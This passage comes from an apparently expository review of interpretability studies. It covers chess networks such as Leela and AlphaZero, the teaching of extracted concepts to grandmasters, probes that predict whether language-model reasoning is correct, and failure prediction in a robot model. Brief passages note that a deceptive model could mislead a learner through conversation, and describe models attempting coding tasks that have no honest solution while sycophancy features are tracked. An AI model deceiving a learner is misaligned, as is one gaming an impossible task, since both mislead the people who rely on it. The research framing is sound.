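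### How well the features separate good lines from bad

Poupart trained the dictionary on lines from 200,000 positions in games between chess programs and tested it on lines from another 20,000. It has 2,048 features, of which about 73 are active at a time, and it accounts for 81% of the variation in the activations. To check the split, Poupart trained linear probes to tell preferred lines from the others and reported their F1 scores. F1 combines precision (the share of inputs labelled "preferred" that are preferred) with recall (the share of preferred inputs that the probe labels correctly).

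| Features given to the probe | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.541 | 0.534 | 0.537 |
| Differing | 0.575 | 0.557 | 0.566 |
| Both | 0.584 | 0.571 | 0.578 |

The paper's text reverses the first two results in the table, stating that the probe does better with the common features. The table is more plausible because training pushed the differing features to separate the lines.

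All three results are weak. If preferred and other lines were equally common in the test, the probes' accuracies were about 54%, 57% and 58%. In that case, a classifier that labelled every input "preferred" would have 50% accuracy but an F1 of 0.667, higher than any in the table. The gap between the two kinds of features is also small, so the split worked only partly at best.

The weak results may have causes other than the features. Leela's network has a separate activation for each square, and the autoencoder works on one square at a time, so a probe may have little relevant information when the important change is on the other side of the board. The labels are probably noisy too. Poupart built the lines from the network's own move preferences, whereas Schut and colleagues took theirs from a tree search. The alternative lines were sampled from moves other than the network's first choice,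 apparently without requiring them to be clearly worse, so some pairs may contrast two nearly equal lines. Poupart doesn't report a probe trained on the original activations, which would have shown how much of the weakness comes from the autoencoder and how much from these other causes.

The results are evidence that the features contain a little information about which line the network prefers. They don't show that the features represent plans. Even an F1 of 0.95 wouldn't show that, because a feature that represents whether the game is going well could achieve the same score.

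Many of the features are also unpromising individually. Of the common features, 153 are dead (active on less than 0.1% of samples). None of the differing features are dead, but 119 are active on more than 10% of samples, which is a lot for a feature that should represent a specific plan. One feature is active mainly on the corner square a1, regardless of what is on it. Another is active on almost every square in one line and on none in a different line, so it acts more like a memory of the first line than a concept.

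Poupart also presents two features that look more meaningful, and acknowledges choosing them by hand. In one example position, the "protection" feature is active on a king, on a safe square for it and along the path between them. The "rook threat" feature is active for a rook that can give check in one position and for a rook that can take a knight in another. Both labels are plausible, but the evidence for each is two boards from the 16 that activated the feature most. If the "rook threat" label is correct, the feature should also be inactive when a rook threatens nothing, and these examples can't show whether it is.

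### Testing the labels

Later work on chess networks has dealt with both weaknesses, but in separate studies. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote an explicit rule for each of about twenty features from a newer Leela network and checked it with a program. Precision is the share of the feature's activations that fit the rule, and recall is the share of cases fitting the rule in which the feature is active.

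| Label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| Own pawn can capture an opponent's piece | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| Opponent's queen threatens checkmate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |

The labels become less accurate as the concepts become more tactical. When the last feature is active, there is usually a checkmate threat, but the feature is inactive for nine out of ten such threats. Lin and colleagues attribute low recall to feature splitting, in which several narrow features divide one human concept between them. A top-16 list would not have shown the missed threats, because it contains only cases in which the feature is active.

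In the same study, three chess players scored features from 1 to 5 for how consistent their activations looked. The two kinds of sparse features averaged 4.15 and 3.73, and single neurons averaged 2.05. The sparse features are therefore much easier to interpret than neurons, although a player can find a pattern consistent and still give it the wrong name.

*Chessformer* (2026) extracts 8,192 features from Maia-3, a network trained to imitate human players. It annotates the first 20 features from each layer rather than hand-picked ones, which is close to a random sample because the features are in arbitrary order. The paper describes these features as highly interpretable, so interpretable features are probably common in such networks, but it doesn't test its annotations against rules.

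Both studies use single positions, so they can't show whether comparing lines finds better features. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) does compare lines, but without using activations. Its method, BinProp, uses language models to find properties that appear in one continuation but not the other, then explains the better move in words. The paper scores each explanation by how well its motif carries over to new positions. BinProp nearly tripled the average score the same models got when asked directly for an explanation.

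This is a demanding test of whether a label is useful to a chess player. It can't show why a particular network chose a move, because the method doesn't examine the network's internals. But the same scoring could test labels for AlphaZero's concept vectors, by checking whether a description written from some of a vector's prototypes can be used to identify its other prototypes.

### Do human concepts fade in deeper layers?

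Lomasov and colleagues applied an adapted version of the sparse vector to the 18-layer chess transformer in which they found human concepts harder to detect in deeper layers. The network plays without search. For each of six themes from the Strategic Test Suite, they compared single positions that had the theme with single positions that lacked it. Their study therefore tests whether the network represents these concepts as directions, but not whether comparing rollouts would find them. They tested layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 with the sparse vector, logistic regression and a small neural network that takes the activations of all 79 tokens as input.

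For the sparse vector, they minimised

$$\lambda\|v\|_1+\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\max\bigl(0,\;v\cdot r_i^{-}-v\cdot r_i^{+}\bigr),$$

where $r_i^{+}$ and $r_i^{-}$ are the activations in pair $i$ and $B$ is the number of pairs. The second term charges for every pair in the wrong order. Like the printed AlphaZero problem, this one has the useless solution $v=0$, which costs nothing. The vectors they found must therefore depend on where training started and when it stopped.

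Accuracy declined with depth for all three methods, typically by 15 to 30 percentage points by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's representations become increasingly alien as its play improves. The measurements support only a narrower conclusion, because the sparse vector and the logistic regression read only the token that the network uses to evaluate its chosen move. In late layers, that token may retain the evaluation but not the concepts behind it, which may survive in other tokens. The small neural network reads every token, but it was only 57–67% accurate on standard chess even at its best, so its decline is hard to interpret.

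The sparse vector did best of the three, but the comparison may not be fair. The vector has no threshold for classifying a single position, so its accuracy is presumably the share of pairs it ranks correctly, which is easier than classifying positions one at a time. For example, if the scores of two groups form bell curves whose means are 1.65 standard deviations apart, the best threshold classifies about 80% of single positions correctly, while ranking pairs by the same scores is correct 88% of the time.

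The group also ran tests on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start so that memorised openings are useless. Experts labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each theme. The table gives the sparse vector's accuracy in per cent.

| Theme | Trained and tested on standard chess | Trained on standard chess, tested on Chess960 | Trained and tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|
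| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7 | 74.6 | 76.5 |
| Kingside pawn advance | 84.6 | 75.8 | 68.7 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 | 72.5 |
| Queenside pawn advance | 83.3 | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 | 65.6 |
| Centre control | 77.2 | 72.9 | 74.6 |

Moving from standard chess to Chess960 reduced accuracy by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across the three methods. This is less than the 10–20% drop described in the paper's text, and most of the accuracy above chance remained.

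Lomasov and colleagues take the drop as evidence that the network memorised patterns and didn't understand the concepts. But the vectors also came from standard chess, so they may reflect incidental features of standard positions that the network doesn't rely on. Training the vectors on Chess960 should remove this problem, but it made accuracy clearly worse for half of the themes, probably because 40 examples per theme are too few to fit a vector in 1,024 dimensions. A larger set of Chess960 positions could show whether the drop comes from the network or from the vectors.

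Evidence from other networks doesn't suggest that human concepts generally fade with depth. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found the concept of the bishop pair most clearly in middle to late layers. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that a Leela network would choose at each of its 15 layers. Its Elo rating rose from about 1,120 at layer 11 to 2,270 at the end, so most of its strength came from the last few layers. Over those layers, its play also became increasingly safe rather than aggressive, as measured with human concepts such as king safety and threats. At least in this network, people can still use familiar concepts to describe the moves chosen at the layers that add most to its strength.

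The depth at which a network does something can also change without any change to its weights. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, an eight-layer network that takes a player's rating as an input. Litman switched off each of its 128 attention heads (the components that move information between squares) in turn and measured the effect on a given move. When the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth of the heads that mattered for knight forks increased by 0.88 layers. The shift was smaller for other moves, but it occurred for every type measured, including blunders. A concept that is hard to read at one layer may therefore be easier to read there at a different rating, so a comparison across layers needs to keep the playing conditions fixed.

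## Teaching extracted concepts to networks and grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tested their unnamed concepts by teaching them, first to a neural network and then to four grandmasters. They reasoned that a learner who grasps a concept should do better on cases they haven't seen before. A person who learns what a beak is, for example, can use that to identify birds in new pictures. Similarly, a chess student who has studied some positions where a concept applies should find better moves in other positions where it applies.

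The lessons contain only positions and AlphaZero's moves or lines. Neither the student networks nor the grandmasters get the concept vector or a description of it, so the test is about the concept's prototypes, the positions that fit its vector. Studying some prototypes should help with the rest more than studying other positions would if the prototypes share an idea, but not if they are an arbitrary collection.

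### A weaker AlphaZero as the student

The student network had to be able to play chess but not yet have learned the concept. The researchers couldn't train one from scratch on a few prototypes, so they used checkpoints, which are copies of AlphaZero saved during its training. For each concept, they chose the latest checkpoint whose top move matched the final version's in fewer than 20% of the concept's test positions.

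They divided the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set. The student then went through the training set 50 times, adjusting its move probabilities towards those of the final AlphaZero, the teacher. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$\sum_{x}\sum_{a}\pi_t(a\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_t(a\mid x)}{\pi_s(a\mid x)}.$$

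Here $\pi_t(a\mid x)$ and $\pi_s(a\mid x)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to move $a$ in position $x$. Suppose a position has two moves, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 while the student gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is $0.8\log 4 - 0.2\log 4$, or about 0.83. If training changes the student's probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence falls to about 0.09, and the student's top move now matches the teacher's. The group scored students by how often their top move matched the teacher's in the test set.

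The students learned quickly. Schut plots results for six concepts, using students that started from a checkpoint taken after 16,000 training iterations. After being taught a concept, the students agreed with the final AlphaZero on that concept's test positions about as often as checkpoints from 64,000 to 256,000 iterations did. This comparison makes the method look better than it is, because AlphaZero had to discover good moves by playing against itself, while the students copied them from a teacher that was already trained.

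This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts, though not all of those necessarily failed to transfer. The journal article attributes the figure to the 20% rule for choosing a student, but that rule can't fully explain it, because a barely trained network would disagree with the final AlphaZero almost everywhere and so would meet the rule for nearly any concept. The group must also have required a minimum level of play or amount of improvement, but the main text gives no threshold for either. The figure may therefore depend partly on how difficult each concept's positions are for a weaker network.

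### What the random positions control for

Any student should improve by imitating a much stronger player. To measure this effect, the group trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, again with AlphaZero's moves as the answers. The students trained on prototypes improved more on the concept's test positions, so imitating a stronger player can't explain the whole gain.

But the students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions. Prototypes seem to be better lessons in general, perhaps because their best move is clearer. To find how much of the gain is specific to the concept, a researcher has to subtract this general advantage. For example, if training on prototypes beat training on random positions by 20 percentage points on the concept's test positions and by 12 points on random ones, only 8 points would be specific to the concept. Even those could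 partly reflect that one test set leaves more room for improvement than the other.

The random split is another weakness. It guarantees that no test position is in the training set, so the students can't have memorised the answers, as Schut points out. But two prototypes can come from the same game a few moves apart, or from the same opening. A student that had learned to play one opening could do well on the test without learning a concept that applies anywhere else. Keeping each game entirely in one set would fix the first problem, and doing the same with each opening would fix the second.

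A random vector can also have thousands of prototypes, so a stricter control would use those. The journal article states that a random vector would lead to no improvement, but its learning curves compare concept prototypes only with random positions.

Schut provides some evidence that the lessons are specific, using a graph that links concepts with related scores. Students trained on one concept took tests on five concepts linked to it and five that weren't. In case the linked concepts were easier, Schut subtracted the scores of students trained on random positions. The remaining gain was significantly larger for the linked concepts in both examples shown, which general improvement at chess would not predict. But linked concepts tend to score high in the same positions, so some of their test positions may have been very similar or identical to the training positions.

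### Four grandmasters

For the human study, Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. One had an Elo rating between 2600 and 2700, and the other three had ratings between 2700 and 2800. The four studied 13 concepts in total, three or four each, with no overlap.

The study had three phases. In the first, the players had two hours to solve four puzzles per concept, for a total of 12 to 16. In the second, they spent an hour studying AlphaZero's analysis of the same puzzles. In the third, they had two hours to solve four new puzzles per concept. Puzzles were randomly assigned to the first or third phase. The players worked at home and wrote down their reasoning along with their moves. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept or what any concept was about.

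AlphaZero's analysis came from searches of up to 10,000 simulations. The group removed lines that the search had barely explored and showed players the main line, along with the second and third most visited alternatives near the start. Showing moves without explaining them resembles how players already study with chess programs, and it avoids the risk of teaching a wrong explanation. But the players had to work out for themselves what four complicated positions had in common, with about four to five minutes for each position.

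The group accepted a prototype as a puzzle only if it passed several filters:

- AlphaZero's estimate of the result had to agree with the average result when it played the position out against itself.
- The final AlphaZero and the version rated 75 points lower had to prefer different moves.
- The position couldn't be one whose solution is already in a tablebase, a database of solved endgames.
- The predicted result (win, draw or loss) had to stay the same throughout the lines shown to the players.

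The researchers didn't require AlphaZero's move to be clearly better than the alternatives. That requirement would have favoured puzzles with a forced tactical solution and excluded many quiet, strategic ones. Without it, a puzzle can have several good answers, but only AlphaZero's move counts as correct.

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's notes gave the wrong reasons for it. The table uses the puzzle counts from the journal article, and the last row is calculated from them.

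| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The preprint gives the fourth player's final score as 44%, which implies 7 of 16 and a total of 24 of 52, a difference too small to matter.

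All four players improved, and nearly half of the total gain came from the first player. If the lesson had no effect and each player was equally likely to do better or worse, all four would still improve one time in sixteen. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call this statistically significant.

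That standard error is too small if it describes the variation across the 13 concepts. The gains are whole numbers that add up to 11, with eight above zero and two below. The least varied set of gains that fits is five 2s, three 1s, three zeros and two losses of 1, which gives a standard error of 0.32 and a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles. If the gains varied somewhat more than this, the interval would include zero. The scores are therefore moderate evidence that the players improved, but much weaker evidence about what caused the improvement.

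### A concept that was learned and one that was not

One player solved none of the four puzzles for a concept before the lesson and two of four after it. Schut describes the concept as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, and using tactical weaknesses to do so.

In one of the first four puzzles, the player put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, which tempts Black to attack it with a pawn on h6, and then retreats to e3. The detour matters in a line where White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. White is better in that line because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, and would be lost otherwise. In another puzzle, AlphaZero moves its queen to d2 to keep a knight out of e4, and prepares to advance a pawn in front of its own king. The player instead advanced a pawn on the other side of the board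 and, after seeing the analysis, called AlphaZero's idea "not natural".

After the lesson, the same player found a bishop move that ties a rook to the defence of a pawn before White starts play on the other side of the board. They also found a bishop move for Black that discourages White's main pawn advance. Both moves fit the description of the concept, but so would many other good chess moves. Neither solution depends on the queen sacrifice or the exposed king that made the earlier puzzles surprising, and a grandmaster might well have found both without the lesson. Schut acknowledges that it isn't obvious what the puzzles have in common.

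A rise from zero to two solved puzzles is also quite possible by chance. Across both phases, the players solved 37 of 103 puzzles, or 36%. If that was their chance of solving any puzzle, before or after the lesson, they would go from none of four to at least two of four on about 8% of concepts, or about one concept in 13, even if nobody learned anything.

According to Schut, one player did not learn a concept that involves playing for space while a pawn down. Before the lesson, the player found AlphaZero's move, a pawn advance on the kingside, but not the slow build-up behind it. In a puzzle after the lesson, the player considered AlphaZero's pawn advance on the queenside but rejected it because Black could try to keep the extra pawn with a rook move. AlphaZero keeps advancing after that reply because it evaluates the rook as badly placed. Schut suggests that people give more weight to material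 and king safety than AlphaZero does, and that they may need more examples to learn this concept. This is plausible, but the second puzzle may just have been harder.

These cases also show that the scoring covers little of a plan. In a puzzle for a different concept, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's first knight move but missed a later knight retreat that was part of the same plan. The method looks for dynamic concepts, which are meant to explain a sequence of moves, but the score depends mainly on the first move. The players' notes partly make up for this, but someone has to judge them, and the thesis doesn't mention whether the judges knew which phase an answer came from.

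### Other explanations for the improvement

The players may have learned something more general than the concepts. Every puzzle came from a position where the final AlphaZero chose a different move from a slightly weaker version, so an hour studying the answers could have taught them to distrust the natural move and look for a quieter or stranger one. That would help them solve the puzzles after the lesson, whatever concepts those involved. The network test controlled for general improvement, but the human study did not, as Schut acknowledges.

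Schut replies that players at this level already work extensively with chess programs, and that learning to think more like one would be valuable anyway. The journal article adds that such players routinely look for non-obvious ideas and are arguably harder to prime. Their experience does make a large general effect less likely, but using chess programs for years is different from having just seen a dozen or more examples of exactly the type of position they were about to face. Schut's point about value is reasonable, but in making it Schut concedes that the improvement may not have come from the extracted concepts.

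The puzzles after the lesson also had to differ from those before it, because the players had seen the answers to the first set. Random allocation prevents a systematic bias towards easier puzzles at the end, but with four puzzles per concept in each phase, one set can easily be harder by chance.

A different design could have dealt with both problems using the same four players. Each player studied different concepts, so the last phase could have also tested players on puzzles from the other players' concepts. If players who had studied a concept did better on its puzzles than players who hadn't, on average over all 13 concepts, neither general practice nor easy puzzles would explain the difference. This design would require more puzzles per player or fewer per concept.

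Using AlphaZero's move as the standard also causes problems. In one position, AlphaZero forced an immediate draw by advancing a pawn. The grandmaster called this "practically definitely a wrong move", because Black could keep playing for a win without risk. AlphaZero treats all drawing moves as equal because it assumes an opponent as strong as itself. In another drawn position, it chose one of several adequate rook and king moves. Schut presents this puzzle as a failure of the filters, because the solution taught little when so many other moves were viable. A player who understood either position could still lose a point on it.

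Agreement with AlphaZero is still a sensible measure of whether someone has learned to predict its choices. Measuring how much each chosen move worsens the expected result would better show whether the lessons improve play, because it would not penalize moves that differ from AlphaZero's but are equally good.

In some cases, the scoring may instead have missed real learning. Schut reports that after the lesson, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, which was marked wrong. They may have understood the new idea without trusting it enough to play it. But the notes from the first phase, before the lesson, would need the same analysis, because strong players consider many moves and may have mentioned AlphaZero's just as often then.

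The 2025 journal version keeps the same design and players but adds the puzzle counts and a discussion of possible priming. It describes the result as a "proof of concept" and calls for a larger study, and a summary on the website of Schut's research group describes the human study as "preliminary". That description is fair, but it fits poorly with the article's suggestion that most of the concepts were learnable. The players' individual answers remain private, so outsiders can't recalculate the standard error or check the grading. The group published all the prototypes from the study, so others could repeat the lessons with more players and a control group, even without access to AlphaZero.

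### Teaching through dialogue

The grandmasters couldn't ask AlphaZero why it had rejected their moves. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try a move and see AlphaZero's reply, which would need only the existing program. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes having a language model teach the concept in conversation. The model would track what the learner already understands and choose its explanations accordingly.

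In a hypothetical chess example, a version of AlphaZero built on a language model might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It would make up a name for a new concept, such as "super_chess_37", to avoid forcing the concept into an existing human category. It would then set puzzles just beyond what the player could solve alone and answer questions about them. Related work on "neologism learning" already adds new words to a language model's vocabulary for concepts that differ slightly from human ones.

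The proposal also includes a more direct test of understanding, in which the learner predicts whether the concept applies to new examples after the lesson and the researcher compares these predictions with the machine's own classification. In chess, the learner would judge whether concept 23 is present in a new position. If the machine's classification is unavailable, Kim and colleagues would measure results instead, such as whether the player's Elo rating improves.

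A concept vector classifies positions, so Schut and colleagues could have run a version of this test by showing the grandmasters a mixture of prototypes and other positions and asking which belonged to the concept. A player who had only become better at guessing AlphaZero's moves would have no particular advantage. The other positions would need to match the prototypes in opening, stage of the game and difficulty, so that players couldn't sort them by superficial differences. Even a perfect score would show only that the player had learned what the vector picks out, and the vector might pick out a confound.

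Conversation makes a controlled study harder because the learner's replies affect what the model teaches next. No two people get the same lesson, and a good result may depend on the learner, the model or a lucky exchange between them. Kim and colleagues also warn that models often can't explain their own behavior accurately. A fluent explanation of a chess concept could therefore be wrong, and a deceptive model could use the conversation to mislead its student. The prediction test helps guard against unintentional errors, because a false explanation should lead to bad predictions on new positions.

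To reduce costs, Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of human learners while developing these methods. The AlphaZero study made a similar substitution by using a network to decide which concepts were teachable. All 13 concepts in the human study had passed that test, but the grandmasters improved on only eight.

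## Recorded successes and failures in reasoning and robotics

AlphaZero's search ranks some lines of play above others, but nothing similar happens when a language model solves an equation or a robot lifts a pot. Researchers instead record many attempts, sort them by outcome into successes and failures, and look for features that are more active in one group than in the other.

Suppose researchers find a feature that is more active when a robot fails. The feature may represent a decision that causes the failure, such as closing the gripper too soon, or a result of the failure, such as the empty gripper. It may also only respond to a task that the robot usually gets wrong, or track how long the attempt has lasted, because failed attempts often run until time is up. Comparing attempts at the same task from the same start rules out task difficulty as the explanation, and comparing them at the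 same moment makes run length less likely. It is harder to tell whether the feature represents a cause of the failure or a result of it.

### Attempts at the same question

Of the reasoning studies, the one by He and colleagues matches its trajectories most closely. Their method, PAIR, compares a correct solution with an incorrect one only if both answer the same question, and only at the same phase. Both solutions begin from the same prompt, so they share a starting state as well as a task. They sampled solutions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B, Gemma3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, all open models. The questions were school maths problems from GSM8K, competition problems from MATH-500, and logic puzzles about three objects.

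The ordinary probe, trained on pooled questions, did poorly at telling correct from incorrect solutions to the same GSM8K question, and no better on the other two benchmarks. Its input is the activation 15% of the way through a solution. The table gives its AUROC (the chance that it scores a random correct solution above a random incorrect one), averaged over the four models.

| Questions | All questions pooled | Within one question |
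|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.72 | 0.52 |

Guessing scores 0.50. Of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, only the DeepSeek model on GSM8K scored about the same within a question (0.62) as it did pooled (0.63).

A second experiment suggests what the probe was detecting. He and colleagues cut GSM8K solutions short, added "The answer is", and had the model complete the sentence 128 times. When they cut a solution near its start, almost none of the completions were correct, yet a small network could already predict from the activations whether the full solution would succeed. The model hadn't worked out the answer by then, so the activations probably reflected how hard the question was. The predictions got worse as the solution went on, then improved towards the end. This may be because the influence of the question fades as the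 model writes, and the solution only later shows whether it is going well.

A probe trained on pooled questions has every reason to learn difficulty, so its failure within a question doesn't prove that the activations lack information about the attempt. PAIR trains on within-question differences directly. For each phase, it reduces the activations to at most 128 principal components and fits a logistic regression to up to 128 pairs per question. Correct and incorrect attempts were generally easier to tell apart in later phases, so the group used the last phase when comparing PAIR with four ordinary probes. These are the AUROCs within a question, again averaged over the four models:

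| Where the probe reads | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way through | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Third step | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Step about 80% of the way through | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Just before the answer | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Last phase (PAIR) | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

PAIR did best, but it had two advantages besides the matching. The ordinary probes were trained on one solution per question (about 350 on MATH-500), while PAIR was trained on 32 per question (up to 11,200). PAIR also reads the end of the solution, while three of the methods it was compared with read earlier points. The probe just before the answer doesn't have that disadvantage, and it trails PAIR by 0.08 on average. Training an ordinary probe on all 32 solutions per question at the last phase would show how much of this gap comes from comparing within questions.

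The group also used each probe to pick one of 32 solutions as the model's final answer. PAIR's picks were correct for 88% of questions on GSM8K, 73% on MATH-500 and 96% on the puzzles, compared with 79%, 71% and 93% for the probe just before the answer. The results for these benchmarks don't include a majority vote among the 32 answers, which is the obvious alternative and needs no access to activations. On a separate multiple-choice test, Llama's majority vote was right on 75% of questions, while at least one of the 32 attempts was right on 97%. The group treats this gap as room for better selection, but they didn't try PAIR on that test, and 32 attempts at a multiple-choice question will often include the right option by luck.

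Attempts at the same question can still differ in ways other than correctness. PAIR matches solutions by relative position, so it can compare the end of a 200-word solution with the end of a 600-word one, and the study reports no check on length. Solutions without a readable answer count as incorrect, so some failures could be easy to spot regardless of how good the reasoning was. The last phase may also represent the model's confidence in its answer. Confident solutions are probably right more often, but the confidence could easily result from sound reasoning without contributing to it.

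### Length as a rival explanation

In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, Furuya and Tanimura (2026) measured how far activations move, mostly ignoring their direction. Let $h_t^l$ be the activation at token $t$ and layer $l$. They calculated the change from one token to the next, $\|h_t^l-h_{t-1}^l\|$, and from one layer to the next, $\|h_t^l-h_t^{l-1}\|$. They rescaled all solutions to a common length and compared the average correct solution with the average incorrect one, without pairing solutions to the same question. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, both changes tended to be larger in correct solutions, especially near the end. The change between tokens differed across many of the higher layers, while the change between layers differed in only a few. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which doesn't have the same training in long reasoning, correct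 and incorrect solutions looked much more alike.

They combined the two measurements into one score for each solution, called StALT. For every token after the first, they take a weighted average over the layers:

$$m_t=\sum_l w_{t,l}\,\|h_t^l-h_{t-1}^l\|, \qquad w_{t,l}=\frac{\exp\|h_t^l-h_t^{l-1}\|}{\sum_{k}\exp\|h_t^k-h_t^{k-1}\|}.$$

StALT is the mean of $m_t$ over the solution, so it measures the average change between tokens, with more weight on the layers that change the activation most. For Qwen3-1.7B on MATH-500, giving all the weight to the layer with the largest change produces the same AUROC to four decimal places. StALT is therefore close to a measure of how far the activation moves at one layer per token.

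StALT needs no training, so it is natural to compare it with another method that needs none. Furuya and Tanimura used solution length in tokens, predicting that shorter solutions are correct. The table averages their AUROCs separately for three Qwen3 models and for the other two reasoning models, SmolLM3-3B and gpt-oss-20b.

| Benchmark | Qwen3: StALT | Qwen3: length | Others: StALT | Others: length |
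|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| GPQA-Diamond (hard science) | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| MMLU-Pro, science and maths | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| MMLU-Pro, other subjects | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.69 |

StALT predicts correctness slightly better than token count in the Qwen3 models, where Furuya and Tanimura discovered the pattern, but token count does better in the other two models. Averaged over all five, length is the better predictor on every benchmark. StALT does measure something besides length, since it still predicted correctness among solutions of similar length for Qwen3-4B on MATH-500. However, that check covers only one model and one benchmark, and it doesn't control for question difficulty, which can vary even when solutions are the same length.

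StALT may reflect how difficult a question is, because it reaches 0.67 for the Qwen3 models on MATH-500 when calculated from only the first quarter of each solution, compared with 0.74 for the whole solution. A study by He and colleagues found a similar early signal, which mostly disappeared when they compared attempts at the same question. Furuya and Tanimura ran each model five times on every benchmark, so they could have made the same comparison on questions where the runs disagreed.

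They interpret a high StALT as a sign that the model is reasoning internally, but acknowledge they haven't isolated a causal mechanism. One of their results fits this interpretation poorly. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-4B had its highest StALT with its thinking mode switched off, when it wrote the shortest solutions. They suggest that long solutions to these questions contain many tokens that only recall facts, which lowers the average. That is possible, but it also means a higher score doesn't reliably indicate more reasoning.

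### Named features along a chain of thought

*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) used directions named after concepts, whereas a score like StALT doesn't identify what the model represents. For each of 1,036 concepts, such as honesty or planning, language models wrote 1,000 stories that show the concept and 1,000 that show its opposite, using shared setups for both. The concept vector is the mean difference between the activations for the two sets of stories.

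The group then applied these vectors to Qwen3-8B's reasoning on 198 GPQA-Diamond questions and 500 MATH-500 problems. They divided each chain of thought into 50 intervals by relative position and measured every feature at layer 18. Correct and incorrect solutions began with similar readings on two uncertainty features. After that, the correct solutions showed less uncertainty than the incorrect ones and shifted sharply towards confidence near the end. The incorrect solutions showed no comparable shift.

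Among the eight features that differed most, correct solutions scored higher on explicit reasoning and on keeping track of intermediate results, while incorrect solutions scored higher on planning, slow thinking and admitting ignorance. Harder questions probably call for more planning and also produce more mistakes, so this is poor evidence that planning makes Qwen3-8B worse at maths. Scherbakov and colleagues gave the two benchmarks equal weight in the uncertainty curves, but they don't mention matching correct and incorrect solutions by question in this comparison, so difficulty could explain most of the differences.

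The vector's late shift towards confidence may also simply reflect wording, since a model that has just found and checked an answer usually writes as though it is sure. An attempt that reached a length limit would lack the shift because it never got to an ending. Selecting features by the size of their difference is another problem, because the largest of 1,036 differences will look impressive partly by luck. If none of the features were related to correctness, about 52 would still pass a test at the 5% level.

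Scherbakov and colleagues also followed three models as they worked on two coding tasks that had no honest solution. Each model attempted each task 32 times. In Qwen3-8B, the features for sycophancy and confirmation bias rose when the agent ran tests and fell when it went back to writing code. The fear feature rose during the attempts in all three models, which the group describes as consistent with a response to repeated failure. But it might rise in any long coding session, and the experiment included no solvable tasks for comparison.

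### Failure features in a robot

A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs movements for a robot. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) studied OpenVLA, an open seven-billion-parameter model of this kind. They ran it in simulation on ten household tasks, each from 50 starting arrangements, for a total of 500 rollouts. 51.6% of the rollouts succeeded, and the rest ran out of time after 520 steps.

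They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on activations from an early layer, averaged over the image. A linear classifier then predicted the outcome from each feature's average over the last 40 steps. On 95 held-out rollouts, the AUROC was 0.81 across all steps, about the same as with the raw activations (0.80). It rose from 0.68 in the first 80 steps to 0.75 in steps 240 to 319.

Rogers and colleagues didn't match successes and failures by task, and success rates varied widely between tasks. OpenVLA put a book in a desk organiser in 80% of its attempts but put two moka pots on a stove in only 12%. Based on the ten published success rates, a predictor that knew only the task would have an AUROC of 0.70 over the 500 rollouts. The features do no better in the first 80 steps, so the early predictions may mostly reflect which task the robot is doing. The later improvement suggests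 that the features also contain information about the attempt itself, but timing also raises the score across all steps, because most of the rollouts still running late on are failures.

A failure warning is useful only if someone can still act on it, so Rogers and colleagues estimated when each failure became unavoidable. They restored saved simulator states and, from each one, ran OpenVLA four times, letting it choose actions partly at random. They defined the point of no return as the first tested state from which the estimated chance of success stayed at or below 10%. Their alarm goes off when the predicted chance of failure exceeds a threshold twice in a row.

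| Threshold | Successes with a false alarm | Failures caught before the point of no return | Median warning for those failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
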